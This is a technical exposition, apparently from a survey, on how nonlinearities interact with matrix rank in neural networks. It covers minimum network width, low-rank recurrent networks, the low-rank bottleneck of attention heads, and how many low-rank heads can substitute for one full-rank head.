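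The exponential function also raises rank without limit, but much of the rank it adds can be too small to use. Take n different values of x and n evenly spaced values of y, all between 0 and 1. The table of products xy has rank one. The table of $e^{xy}$ has rank n, because its columns are successive powers of $e^{hx}$, multiplied by a fixed factor in each row, where h is the spacing of the y values. If a combination of columns vanished in every row, it would give a polynomial of degree below n with n different roots, so its coefficients must all be zero.

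The power series shows how small the gain is:

$$e^{xy}=1+xy+\frac{x^2y^2}{2}+\frac{x^3y^3}{6}+\dots$$

Each term is a table of rank one. This is a special case of a theorem by Amini and colleagues, cited in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019). Raising every entry of a rank-q table to the power p gives a rank of at most $\binom{q+p-1}{p}$, which is 1 when q is 1. The first few terms of the series therefore give a low-rank table, and its error shrinks faster than exponentially as terms are added. The number of terms needed to match $e^{xy}$ to within rounding error does not depend on n:

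| Number format | Rounding error between 1 and 2 | Rank that matches the table |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 6 |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 |
| 64-bit | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 19 |

With a thousand values each of x and y, the exact rank is 1,000, but the twelfth singular value is less than 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest.

The range of the inputs matters as much as the function. Take the table with entries $e^{xy}$. Dividing each row by $e^{x^2/2}$ and each column by $e^{y^2/2}$ leaves the rank unchanged and turns the entries into $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$. If x and y take the values 0, 4, 8, ..., every entry is within 0.0004 of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, so the high rank easily survives rounding. Softmax applies the exponential to an attention head's scores, so the size of those scores matters there too.

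Polynomial approximation explains both examples. If a polynomial of low degree closely matches the nonlinearity over the range of the entries, a table of fairly low rank closely matches the table after the nonlinearity is applied. *Polynomial Tensor Sketch for Element-wise Function of Low-Rank Matrix* (Han, Avron and Shin, 2019) uses this fact to compress such tables without calculating every entry. The exponential is smooth, so a few terms suffice over a short range. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the error of the best polynomial falls only in inverse proportion to its degree.

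Steep functions behave more like ReLU. *Matrix Completion Under Monotonic Single Index Models* (2015) applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to every entry of a 30 × 20 matrix of rank five. As the sigmoid became steeper, both the rank and the effective rank, which ignores small singular values, grew rapidly. Weak nonlinearities can raise the exact rank just as much while adding only small singular values. *Lower Bounds on the Generalization Error of Nonlinear Learning Models* (2021) proves this for the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters.

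Some versions of rank can stay the same after a nonlinearity. *Using oriented matroids to find low rank structure in presence of nonlinearity* (2023) studies one of these, the monotone rank of a matrix, which is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries are in the same order of size as the original's. A strictly increasing function applied to each entry preserves this order, so it leaves the monotone rank unchanged. For some matrices the monotone rank grows like the square root of the matrix's size, so a counting argument can use it as a premise. But it is preserved only when the function acts on each entry separately, and the next layer of a network mixes the entries again.

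### What a nonlinearity cannot add

As x in the ReLU example increases continuously from 0 to n, the n activations trace a path that turns in a new direction at each whole number. The path's linear dimension (the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it) is therefore n, but its intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to locate a nearby point on it) is still one.

A map that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L, called a Lipschitz map, cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of a set. Suppose that it takes about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ balls of radius ε to cover a set of intrinsic dimension k. The map sends each ball into a ball of radius Lε, so the same number of these balls covers the image, and the exponent k cannot rise. Linear maps, ReLU and the other usual activation functions are Lipschitz, and so is attention when its inputs are bounded, so composing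 any number of these layers cannot raise the intrinsic dimension either.

Continuity alone does not prevent a map from raising dimension. In 1890 Peano constructed a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. A network can approximate such a curve with a path that comes within ε of every point, but in a square of side 1 that path must be at least roughly 1/(2ε) long, so the network must stretch its input more as ε falls.

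No continuous one-to-one map can compress k + 1 freely varying real numbers into k dimensions. This follows from invariance of domain, Brouwer's 1912 theorem that a continuous one-to-one map from an open set in n dimensions into n-dimensional space has an open image. If such a compression existed, adding a coordinate that is always zero would give a continuous one-to-one map into k + 1 dimensions. The image would have to be open, but it would lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, which contains no nonempty open set of the larger space.

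This limit holds even if some error is allowed, unlike the limit on the rank needed to tell items apart. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from a sphere in k + 1 dimensions into k dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same value. If the k + 1 variables each range from 0 to 1, their possible values include a sphere of radius 1/2. Some two inputs at a distance of 1 therefore produce identical activations, and any readout is off by at least 1/2 on at least one of them.

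The limit applies to the worst input, and a network can do much better on most inputs. For example, two numbers between 0 and 1 can be stored in one by rounding the first down to two decimals and adding a hundredth of the second. The pair (0.374, 0.82) becomes 0.3782, from which a readout recovers the first number to within 0.01 and the second exactly. The stored number jumps whenever the first number crosses a multiple of 0.01. A continuous network must replace each jump with a steep slope, and it decodes inputs on the slopes wrongly. Larger weights make the slopes narrower, so a designer can make these inputs arbitrarily rare. The stored number also needs enough digits to hold both numbers.

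The theorem does not restrict discrete variables, because a finite set of points has dimension zero. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a single number can store any of them by using one binary digit per feature. Precision is still a limit, since $k$ numbers of $p$ bits each can take at most $2^{kp}$ different values. Sparse discrete features can be compressed further. Every number in a computer is discrete, so invariance of domain describes an idealised network. It is a good description when the network does not use the last digits of its activations to carry separate information.

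A rank bound on a component therefore generally no longer holds after the next nonlinearity, but a bound on the number of independent continuous variables still does. If an MLP layer with 4,096 neurons received only the output of an attention head with r = 128, its activations could have a linear dimension of 4,096 but an intrinsic dimension of at most 128. In a real transformer, the MLP layer also receives everything else in the residual stream, so the intrinsic dimension of its activations can exceed 128.

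### The minimum width of a network

The limit on dimension also restricts what very deep networks can compute. In *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, Hanin and Sellke (2017) considered ReLU networks without skip connections, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. They asked how wide the hidden layers must be to approximate every continuous function on a cube to any accuracy at every point, if depth is unlimited. With $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, the minimum width w satisfies

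$$d_{in}+1\le w\le d_{in}+d_{out}.$$

For a single output, the minimum width is exactly $d_{in}+1$. In the construction, $d_{in}$ neurons carry the input forward from layer to layer, and the others hold a provisional answer, which each step corrects by taking a maximum or a minimum. The network may have to be very deep. For a function of ten inputs with bounded slope, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the depth by 2,048.

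With one neuron fewer per layer, simple functions are out of reach. Hanin and Sellke's example is the squared distance from the centre of the cube. Suppose that a network of width $d_{in}$ came within 1/16 of this function throughout the ball of radius 1/2 around the centre. Its output would be below 1/16 at the centre, between 1/16 and 3/16 on the sphere where the squared distance is 1/8, and above 3/16 on the ball's surface. There are two cases:

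- Every neuron is active at every point of the middle sphere. The network is then linear, apart from a constant, throughout the region inside. Its output at the centre must lie between its outputs on the sphere, so it cannot be below 1/16.
- Some neuron is inactive at a point of the middle sphere. Hanin and Sellke prove that the output then stays constant along a connected set that runs from this point to infinity. This set crosses the ball's surface, where the output should be above 3/16.

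Both cases are impossible, so every network of this width, whatever its depth, has an error of at least 1/16 somewhere in the ball. A network that always outputs 1/8 has a maximum error of 1/8 in the ball.

*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) extends the result to sigmoids and many other activation functions. A level set of a function is the set of all inputs that give a particular output. If no layer is wider than the number of inputs n ≥ 2, the network cannot approximate any function with a level set that has a bounded piece. This excludes every function with an isolated peak or dip, and every classifier whose decision boundary forms a closed loop. The proof slightly alters the network so that all layers but the last form a continuous one-to-one map. By invariance of domain, the image of this map is open. The last layer gives the same output everywhere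 on a flat surface, and the part of that surface inside the image does not include its own edge, so the corresponding inputs extend to infinity.

Johnson trained two small networks to separate a disc of points from a ring around it. The network with six hidden layers of two neurons each left a narrow gap in the boundary, while the one with a single hidden layer of three neurons easily closed the boundary.

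The narrow gap suggests why the limit is milder for average error. Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that the minimum width is exactly the largest of $d_{in}$, $d_{out}$ and 2 when the error is averaged over the cube. Their networks encode the input as a single number and then decode it, much like the two-decimal code above. If the first layer has fewer than $d_{in}$ neurons, some functions cannot be approximated to arbitrarily small average error, because the layer's linear map loses a direction of the input before any nonlinearity acts.

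Skip connections remove the width requirement in another way. Hanin and Sellke note that hidden layers with one neuron each are enough if every layer can also draw on the original input and add to the final output. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, show that ordinary residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help even when the width is fixed. A residual layer can compute

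$$|x| = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which folds the space along a plane. Without such folds, a network with three neurons per layer and an increasing neuron function cannot separate two interlocked rings at any depth. Invertible linear maps and increasing functions leave the rings linked, and a map that flattens the space makes them intersect.

Ren and Lim tested this with 30 training runs at each depth. No plain ReLU network of width three classified more than 92.8% of new points correctly, while ReLU networks with residual connections reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, can also fold the space, and its best runs reached 100% at depths of 5, 8 and 12. The theorem does not explain all the failures. At 20 layers, plain ReLU networks averaged only 50.3%, which Ren and Lim attribute partly to the difficulty of training.

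Transformers have residual connections, so the stricter bounds for plain networks do not apply to them. Invariance of domain still applies, since folding loses information. After the fold above, no later layer can recover the sign of x from |x|.

### Low-rank recurrent networks

Recurrent networks show what a limit on continuous variables leaves open. In these networks, which neuroscientists use as models of brain activity, the same units act on one another repeatedly over time. With d units, a common model is

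$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+J\phi(x)+b,$$

where x is the vector of the units' total inputs, J holds the connection strengths, φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh applied to each unit, b is a constant external input, and τ sets the speed. If J has rank r, it can be written as $J=\frac1d\sum_{s=1}^r u_s v_s^\top$. The units then affect one another only along the directions $u_1,\dots,u_r$, and activity in every other direction decays to the level set by the external input. After this decay,

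$$x=b+\kappa_1u_1+\dots+\kappa_ru_r,$$

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_s}{dt}=-\kappa_s+\frac1d\,v_s^\top\phi\big(b+\kappa_1u_1+\dots+\kappa_ru_r\big).$$

The r numbers κ describe the network's state completely. The firing rates φ(x) can span many more dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension is also at most r.

The last term of the second equation has the form of a neural network with r inputs, d hidden neurons and r outputs. A wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so the rank hardly restricts how the r variables change. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, prove that a rank-r network with enough populations can approximate any r-dimensional dynamical system in a bounded region, provided that the system's rates of change are bounded and piecewise continuous. A population is a group of units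 whose connection strengths come from the same Gaussian distribution. The theorem does not bound the number of populations a given system needs.

The number of populations can matter more than the rank. Beiran and colleagues show that a network with one population, whose connection vectors average zero, has at most two stable resting states at any rank, while a rank-one network with two populations can have three. In their example, one population pushes activity back towards zero but saturates early, after which the other dominates and holds the activity away from zero on either side. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, rank-one connections were enough for the task, but the number of populations constrained what the network could compute with its single variable.

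Real connection matrices rarely have exactly low rank. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, added a random matrix to a low-rank one, so the sum generally had full rank. When a network of 3,500 units with a rank-one structured part received a sudden input, individual units responded very differently from one another, but the average path of the activity stayed in the plane spanned by u and b. The random part added activity outside this plane, and stronger random connections added more. Two structured dimensions were enough for tasks that required different responses to the same evidence depending on context.

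Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, found that deleting connections at random also makes a low-rank matrix formally full-rank. But a few eigenvalues still stand apart from the rest, so the low-rank structure remains visible.

The external input can also add dimensions. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) shows that the activity of a low-rank network can become high-dimensional unless its random inputs are low-dimensional. Measuring many active dimensions therefore does not prove that the connection matrix has high rank.

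When the rank is exact and the input is constant, counting variables rules out some behaviour. A rank-one network cannot settle into a repeating cycle, because its one variable would have to pass through the same value in both directions, and the equation gives only one direction for each value. A rank-two network can cycle, but chaos needs at least rank three, by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem on motion in a plane. Storing discrete facts has no such threshold. A rank-one network with eight stable resting states can store the answers to three yes-or-no questions, although it cannot hold two independent continuous quantities.

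## Which attention patterns a low-rank head can produce

An attention head computes a table of scores with rank at most r. Softmax turns it into a table of attention weights whose rank can be as high as N, the number of tokens. The rank limit on the scores still restricts which weights the head can produce, but the degree of restriction depends on how exactly the head has to produce them.

### The low-rank bottleneck

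Let $q_i$ be the query vector of token i and $k_j$ the key vector of token j, both of length r. The score is $s_{ij}=q_i^\top k_j$, and the weight that token i gives token j is $A_{ij}=e^{s_{ij}}/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ makes row i add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log A_{ij}=s_{ij}-\log Z_i .$$

As in a language model's output layer, the second term adds at most one to the rank of the first, so the table of log-weights has rank at most r + 1. Most N × N patterns of positive weights have log-weights of rank N, so a head needs r to be at least N − 1 to produce such a pattern exactly.

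A head dimension of N − 1 is also enough when the token vectors are linearly independent. Subtracting the first entry of each row of log A from the whole row leaves the attention weights unchanged and makes the first column zero. The resulting score matrix therefore has rank at most N − 1, and suitable query and key weights can produce any such matrix.

In most language models a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of the table is missing. The weights from the later half of the tokens to the earlier half still form a complete block. The same argument applies to that block, so some of these patterns need r to be at least N/2 − 1.

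Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, gave the bottleneck its name. Their theorem has two parts, and both assume that the head dimension r equals the width d:

- If r ≥ N, then for every set of N linearly independent token vectors and every pattern of positive weights, some query and key weights produce the pattern exactly.
- If r < N, then there are some token vectors and some pattern that no query and key weights produce.

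The first part lets the weights depend on both the text and the pattern, so it covers one text at a time. The second part claims only that failure occurs for some texts. The proof covers only two tokens with one-dimensional vectors, 1 and 0. The second token's query is then zero, so that token must attend equally to both. The log-weight argument is more general because it holds for every choice of token vectors.

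Bhojanapalli and his co-authors used the theorem to explain results with BERT-large, a 2018 language model from Google. Its width is 1,024, and it trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens. Going from 8 heads to 32 reduced the head dimension from 128, the length of the texts, to 32, and the model's F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, fell from 90.89 to 90.45. They proposed setting the head dimension to the length of the text, regardless of the number of heads. A model half as wide, with 32 heads of dimension 128, scored 90.95 with slightly fewer parameters.

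The theorem does not explain all the gains. In a language-modelling experiment on texts of up to 256 tokens, models with the head dimension fixed at 32, far below the threshold, still beat standard models twice as wide. Current models are also far below the threshold, because head dimensions have stayed small while texts have grown to many thousands of tokens.

### One hundred tokens that attend to themselves

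Suppose each of 100 tokens attends to itself with weight 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 99. Each log-weight on the diagonal is ln 9,801 ≈ 9.19 higher than the others. Subtracting the off-diagonal value from every entry leaves 9.19 times the identity matrix, which has rank 100. This subtraction only changes the constant in each row, so the rank must still be at most r + 1, and the head needs r to be at least 99.

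If every weight, including the tiny ones, can be wrong by a factor of up to two, each log-weight can move by up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Once the rows are rescaled so that the diagonal entries equal 1, the other entries are at most 0.082 in absolute value. The trace bound used earlier for approximate rank then gives a rank of at least 61, so the head still needs at least 60 dimensions.

If the weight on the token itself must be at least 0.99 and the rest may go anywhere, two dimensions are enough. Place the tokens on a circle as before and let the score be $\beta\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, where β is the logit scale, the score of a token for itself. Almost all the misplaced weight goes to the two nearest neighbours, so the condition is

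$$2e^{-\beta(1-\cos(2\pi/100))}\le\frac{0.01}{0.99}.$$

The gap $1-\cos(2\pi/100)$ is 0.00197, which gives β ≈ 2,680. A few more dimensions reduce this number greatly:

| Code for 100 tokens | Head dimension | Logit scale for a weight of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a circle | 2 | 2,680 |
| Points on a sphere | 3 | About 90 |
| Seven-digit binary numbers | 7 | 23 |
| Vectors at equal angles | 99 | 9.1 |

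The binary code gives each token a different string of seven signs, each divided by √7. A token that differs from token i in h signs has a score 2βh/7 lower than i's. If all 128 strings are in use, the exponentials of these differences add up to $(1+e^{-2\beta/7})^7$, and the weight on the right token is one divided by this sum. The weight is 0.99 when β ≈ 23, and higher at the same β if fewer strings are in use.

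The advantage of the binary code grows with the number of tokens N, because the scale needed on the circle increases with N². For a million tokens, the circle needs a scale of about 3 × 10¹¹, while a 20-digit binary code needs a scale of 76.

The circle also requires more precision than the binary code. At a scale of 2,680, a token's own score exceeds its neighbours' by only 5.3, while bfloat16 numbers near 2,680 are 16 apart. A head that stored its scores in this format could easily fail to distinguish a token from its neighbours. With the binary code, the smallest difference is 6.5, which is much larger than the 0.125 gap between bfloat16 numbers near 23.

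Both codes work just as well when tokens attend to other tokens. Each token's query only has to match its target's key, so seven dimensions are enough for any pattern in which each of 100 tokens attends to one token. The polynomial used earlier to retrieve sets of documents extends this to k targets. It gives them all the same score and every other token a lower one, so 2k dimensions are enough to divide attention almost evenly among any k tokens, if the scores can be large enough.

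### Any sparse pattern in about log N dimensions

*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) proves that, for fixed k and fixed error, a head dimension of order log N is enough to approximate any attention pattern with at most k nonzero weights in each row and column. The same query and key weights work for every such pattern, provided that the token vectors suit the pattern. The approximation allows a token that should get no weight to get up to $\varepsilon_1$ times the weight of any intended target, and it allows the ratio between the weights of two targets to be wrong by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon_2}$.

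The construction has four steps:

1. Write down a table of desired scores. A score is zero where the pattern has a zero. Elsewhere it is the logarithm of the weight divided by the smallest nonzero weight in its row, plus $\log(1/\varepsilon_1)+\varepsilon_2$.
2. Factor this table exactly with a singular value decomposition. This gives each token a query vector and a key vector of length N.
3. Project all these vectors onto the same random subspace of dimension r/2 and rescale them. With probability above 1/(N + 2), every difference between two scores in a row changes by less than $\varepsilon_2$, so about N attempts should find a suitable subspace.
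4. Store each token's two short vectors side by side in its residual-stream vector. The fixed query weights read the first half, and the fixed key weights read the second.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row, so the weights have the right ratios. The same proof works when tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

The theorem describes how the required dimension grows with N, but its constants are large. For N = 512, one target per token, $\varepsilon_1=0.15$ and $\varepsilon_2=1.41$, the formula gives about 3,400 dimensions, above the theorem's limit of 2N = 1,024. The procedure itself found working vectors with 300 dimensions. For N = 100, the formula exceeds 2N at every permitted error. Likhosherstov et al. also ran simulations with N between 512 and 3,072, and the smallest working dimension followed a logarithmic curve in all twelve settings.

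A fixed $\varepsilon_1$ is also a weaker guarantee than a fixed share of the attention. With $\varepsilon_1=0.15$ and N = 512, the 511 unwanted tokens could together receive over 70 times the target's weight. Keeping their total at 1% requires an $\varepsilon_1$ proportional to 1/N, which makes the formula grow like (log N)³.

This theorem does not contradict the bottleneck because the two results order their quantifiers differently. Bhojanapalli et al. fix the token vectors and look for weights that produce the pattern exactly. Likhosherstov et al. fix the weights and choose the token vectors, which therefore already contain a compressed description of which tokens each token should attend to. In a real network, earlier layers would have to compute this description. The theorem therefore shows that the head's rank does not prevent sparse attention, but not that a network can compute the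 right pattern.

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) proves a related result about the head's output. In the task it studies, each token specifies q positions, and the head must return the average of the vectors at those positions. At fixed numerical precision, a single head can do this approximately with a dimension that grows like q log N, where N is the length of the text. With unlimited precision, the required dimension grows like q and doesn't depend on N.

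### Heads with bounded scores

Sharp attention needs a wide range of scores, whatever the head dimension. If the scores in a row differ by at most R, no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^R}{e^R+N-1}.$$

For R = 10 and a text of 100,000 tokens, this limit is 18%. Measuring the range of a head's scores can therefore rule out a claim that is consistent with the head's rank.

Bounded scores also make the whole table of weights close to a table of low rank, by the polynomial argument used earlier for the exponential. Applying a polynomial of degree g to every entry of a table of rank r gives a table of rank at most $\binom{r+g}{g}$, whatever N is, and dividing each row by its sum does not raise the rank. *RoPE Attention Can Be Trained in Almost Linear Time* (2024) gives the degree needed for scores between 0 and B and an error of ε. Up to a constant, it is the larger of B and

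$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(\log(1/\varepsilon)/B)}.$$

Alman and Song used this idea in 2023 to compute attention faster. As *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (2026) explains, their algorithm takes nearly linear time in N if the head dimension is of order log N and the entries of the queries, keys and values grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log N}$. If the entries reach that order, no algorithm can achieve a very small error in much less than N² steps unless a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is false. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) extends this conditional lower bound to errors so large that it rules out every nontrivial approximation guarantee. *Poly-attention* (2026) applies the polynomial method to heads whose scores depend on more than two tokens at once.

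The hardness results concern worst-case computing time. They rule out a general method for quickly finding very low-rank approximations, but a particular trained head may still have such an approximation.

The rank bound is also loose for heads of ordinary size. With r = 64 and scores between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree three matches the exponential to within about 0.05, but the resulting bound on the rank is 47,905. This doesn't restrict the attention matrix of a text with fewer tokens than that, because the matrix's rank can't exceed the number of tokens.

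### How many relations a layer can store

A head may also have to store which tokens go together, such as countries and their capitals. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asked how many such relations the query and key weights of one layer can hold for a given total head dimension rH. There are n items, and E ordered pairs of them are related. In any text, the layer must find every related pair among the items present.

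Adler's lower bound comes from counting. The layer has 2drH query and key weights. If each carries b bits, they have at most $2^{2bdrH}$ settings. There are $\binom{n(n-1)}{E}$ possible sets of E related pairs, and each needs its own setting, so, ignoring a small constant,

$$rH\ge\frac{1}{2bd}\log_2\binom{n(n-1)}{E}.$$

For a fixed number of bits per weight, the required budget grows at least as fast as (E/d) log(n²/E). A second proof allows any number of bits per weight, but assumes bounded weights and item vectors and a fixed margin between the scores of related and unrelated pairs.

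Like the 2024 bound by Adler and Shavit, this bound applies to a whole class, not to any particular member. It also assumes that the item vectors are the same for every relation. Adler writes that the bound still applies to learned embeddings, but the count includes only the query and key weights. If training can adapt the item vectors to one relation, each vector can contain the binary code of its partner, and a single head of about log₂ n dimensions is enough for any one-to-one relation.

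Counting parameters rules out little at realistic sizes, even for arbitrary relations. A single head with d = 8,192 and r = 128 has 2.1 million query and key weights. Specifying an arbitrary one-to-one matching of 100,000 items takes about 1.5 million bits, so the count would not rule out such a matching even if each weight stored only one bit.

Adler also constructed layers that come close to the bound when each item has one partner. Every item gets a random signature, a string of signs whose length is of order log n. The construction divides the items into n/d groups of d and assigns one head to each group. The head's query weights turn an item's vector into its partner's signature, and its key weights turn the partner's vector into that same signature, so related pairs have high scores. The total budget is of order (n/d) log n.

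Using several heads helps because the item vectors overlap when n is greater than d, and the resulting interference grows with the number of items a head handles. In the same construction, one head handling all n items would need about (n/d)² log n dimensions, which is n/d times what the separate heads need in total. Adler notes that a different single-head design might need fewer.

In this version, the layer takes the highest score from any head. If it instead uses softmax and adds up attention weights across heads, the construction needs another factor of log n. Adler does not know whether this factor is necessary.

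Adler then trained query and key weights on random one-to-one relations among 64 to 512 items, with fixed random vectors of width 16 to 64. Accuracy rose abruptly at a budget of about 1.19 (n log n)/d. The best number of heads grew with n/d, and at the threshold each head had only 5 to 24 dimensions. With softmax, using several heads had the same advantage, but the required budgets were larger.

The most realistic experiment used one full transformer layer and the fixed embeddings of 6,144 tokens from GPT-2. The layer had to recall a token's partner from its weights and then find what the text paired with that partner. All the information it needed from the text was in one position. With a total head dimension of 512, layers with several heads came close to perfect accuracy. With one head, some training runs failed completely, and the others stopped at about 81%. Only some runs failed completely,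 which suggests that training contributed to the gap, so the result does not cleanly measure what a single head can represent.

### Counting with overlapping embeddings

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, studied a task in which softmax reduces the number of dimensions needed. For each token in a text, a one-layer model must report how many times that token appears. The main experiments used 32 kinds of token and texts of ten tokens.

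The model can count 32 kinds of token with fewer than 32 dimensions, although a count of one dimension per kind would suggest that it needs all 32. Thirty-two dimensions allow perpendicular embeddings. With fewer, embeddings overlap and tokens of other kinds disturb the count, but the answer is a whole number, so small disturbances don't change it. Behrens and her co-authors built models without softmax that count perfectly in 12 to 30 dimensions, depending on the design. With softmax, $\lceil\log_2(T+1)\rceil+2$ dimensions are enough for T kinds of token, which is eight for T = 32, because large scores make the weights on other kinds of token negligible even though the embeddings overlap.

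One of these designs starts every text with a special token. A token that appears k times divides its attention almost equally among its k copies and the special token, so the special token gets a weight of about 1/(k + 1). A single neuron can compute the count from this weight. Without the special token, the attention weights add up to one whatever the count is, so a direction shared by all tokens carries no information about the count. The design then needs 32 neurons, one for each kind of token.

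The performance of trained models agreed well with these dimensions. Behrens and her co-authors also describe a solution in two dimensions, but the precision it needs grows with the vocabulary size and the length of the text. They consider it unrealistic to expect training at finite precision to find it.

### Claims that a rank count can exclude

Softmax preserves the order of the scores in each row, so bounds on sign rank apply directly to attention weights. If each token gives more weight to every token related to it than to any unrelated token, r must be at least the relation's sign rank minus one, as in document retrieval.

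For example, suppose each token has a 15-bit string, and two tokens are related when their entry in the Hadamard matrix described earlier is +1. By Forster's theorem, the sign rank of this relation is at least 182, so a head with r = 128 cannot produce this attention pattern. Larger weights, higher precision, or a better encoding by earlier layers would not help. The argument requires that all the strings occur in the same text, or that each token's query and key be independent of the rest of the text. Otherwise, earlier layers could compute vectors that work only for the few strings present.

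Most proposed descriptions of attention heads involve much simpler relations. A head needs only two dimensions to attend to the previous token if the tokens' vectors encode their positions as points on a circle. Two dimensions are also enough to attend to earlier copies of the same token if each distinct token has its own point on a circle. A rank count therefore cannot rule out either claim for a head of ordinary size, though the range of the head's scores may be too narrow to make the attention as sharp as the claim requires.

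## Whether more heads or layers make up for low rank

Together, the low-rank heads of a layer can usually write to every dimension of the residual stream, but this doesn't mean they can make every comparison that a single head of rank d could.

### Choosing the nearer of two points

A layer is given a query $y$ and two candidates $x_1$ and $x_2$, all unit vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and must return the candidate nearer to $y$. One head of rank $d$ can do this as accurately as desired. The squared distance from $x_i$ to $y$ is $2-2x_i^\top y$, so the nearer candidate has the larger inner product with $y$. If the query-key matrix is a large multiple of the identity and the value-output matrix is the identity, softmax puts almost all the weight on that candidate and the head copies it. The same weights work for any number of candidates.

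Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, the published version of their 2024 paper, prove that low-rank heads cannot match this unless there are very many of them. The candidates are random perpendicular vectors, y is a random unit vector, and the layer outputs

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} V_h\big(a_h x_1+(1-a_h)\,x_2\big).$$

Here $V_h$ is any d × d matrix, and $a_h$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that head h computes, by any rule, from y and from r linear measurements of each candidate. For some universal constants c, c′, C and C′, the average squared error is at least ε in each of two cases:

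- High accuracy: $r\le d-3$, $\varepsilon\le c/(d+1)$ and $H\le C\,2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$.
- High dimension: $d\ge5$, $\varepsilon\ge c'/(d-2e^2r)$ and

$$H\le\frac12\left(\frac{1}{2e}\cdot\frac{d}{r+C'/\varepsilon}\right)^{C'/\varepsilon}.$$

In the first case, the required number of heads is exponential in d when r is a small fraction of d, but the bound becomes trivial once r reaches d/2. In the second case, the required number grows as a power of d/r, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε.

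The theorem does not restrict how the attention weights are computed, so it covers softmax with scores of any size, position encodings, and even a neural network that computes the weights. It also allows unlimited precision. But it requires the layer's output to be a plain sum over heads, so it does not cover an attention layer followed by an MLP.

### Why extra heads help so slowly

A head that always gives both candidates a weight of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.5. To do better, the layer has to respond to the sign of $x^\top y$, where $x=x_1-x_2$. The sign is a step function, which Amsel and colleagues expand in spherical harmonics, polynomials on the sphere grouped by degree. In high dimensions, the parts of degree 1, 3 and 5 make up about 64%, 11% and 5% of the step function's squared size. The even-degree parts are zero, and the remaining parts shrink slowly as the degree increases.

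Heads can easily split the linear part among themselves. With d = 8,192 and r = 128, each of 64 heads can take its own block of 128 coordinates and shift its weights away from 1/2 by a small multiple of that block's contribution to $x^\top y$. The contributions add up to $x^\top y$, and the error falls to about 0.18.

The cubic part involves products of three coordinates, and a head can form these only from its own r measurements, so its share of all such products is about $(r/d)^3$. The task is the same in every direction, so the cubic part is equally strong in all of them, and no head can capture much more than its share. The identity matrix is hard to approximate with a low-rank matrix for the same reason, since all its singular values are equal. Capturing the whole cubic part would take roughly 64³, or 260,000, heads, and the part of degree five would take about a billion. A layer with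 64 heads therefore cannot get its error much below 0.18. A smaller error requires capturing parts of higher degree, which is why 1/ε appears in the exponent.

The exact exponent in the number of heads required is unknown. For heads of rank one, the lower bound is of order $d^{1/(4\varepsilon)}$, while the best construction in the paper needs about $d^{2/\varepsilon^2}$ heads. Amsel and colleagues also construct a more complicated target by adding and subtracting $2d^2+1$ nearest-point functions with different biases. Full-rank attention can approximate this target to any accuracy with $2d^2+2$ heads. Low-rank heads have an error above 1/40 unless their number or the size of their output weights is exponential in $d - r$.

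They trained complete transformers, with MLPs and residual connections, on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. The task was to find the farthest point from each point, since every point is its own nearest neighbour. One-layer models learned this accurately only with heads of rank 64. More layers helped the low-rank models, but the best of them, with five layers and rank-32 heads, did no better than a one-layer model with a single rank-64 head, which had far fewer attention parameters. The comparison leaves out some five-layer models that seem to have trained badly.

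They also repeated a well-known experiment in which a transformer learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The original model had eight heads. Models with the same number of parameters but fewer, higher-rank heads were significantly more accurate. Both experiments measure how well the models performed after training, and the low-rank models may be able to represent better solutions than training found.

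### A second layer

Amsel and colleagues use a majority vote to prove that a nonlinear step after the sum makes the two-candidate task much easier. A rank-one head with random weights returns the nearer candidate slightly more than half the time, about 50.3% in 8,192 dimensions. For any given input, the votes of different random heads are independent, so with enough heads the majority is usually right. Each candidate has a label in extra coordinates, so the sum of the heads' outputs records how many heads chose each candidate. The second layer then copies the candidate whose label has the most votes. A single layer can only average the votes, which gives an almost linear function of $x^\top y$ and the same error of 0.18.

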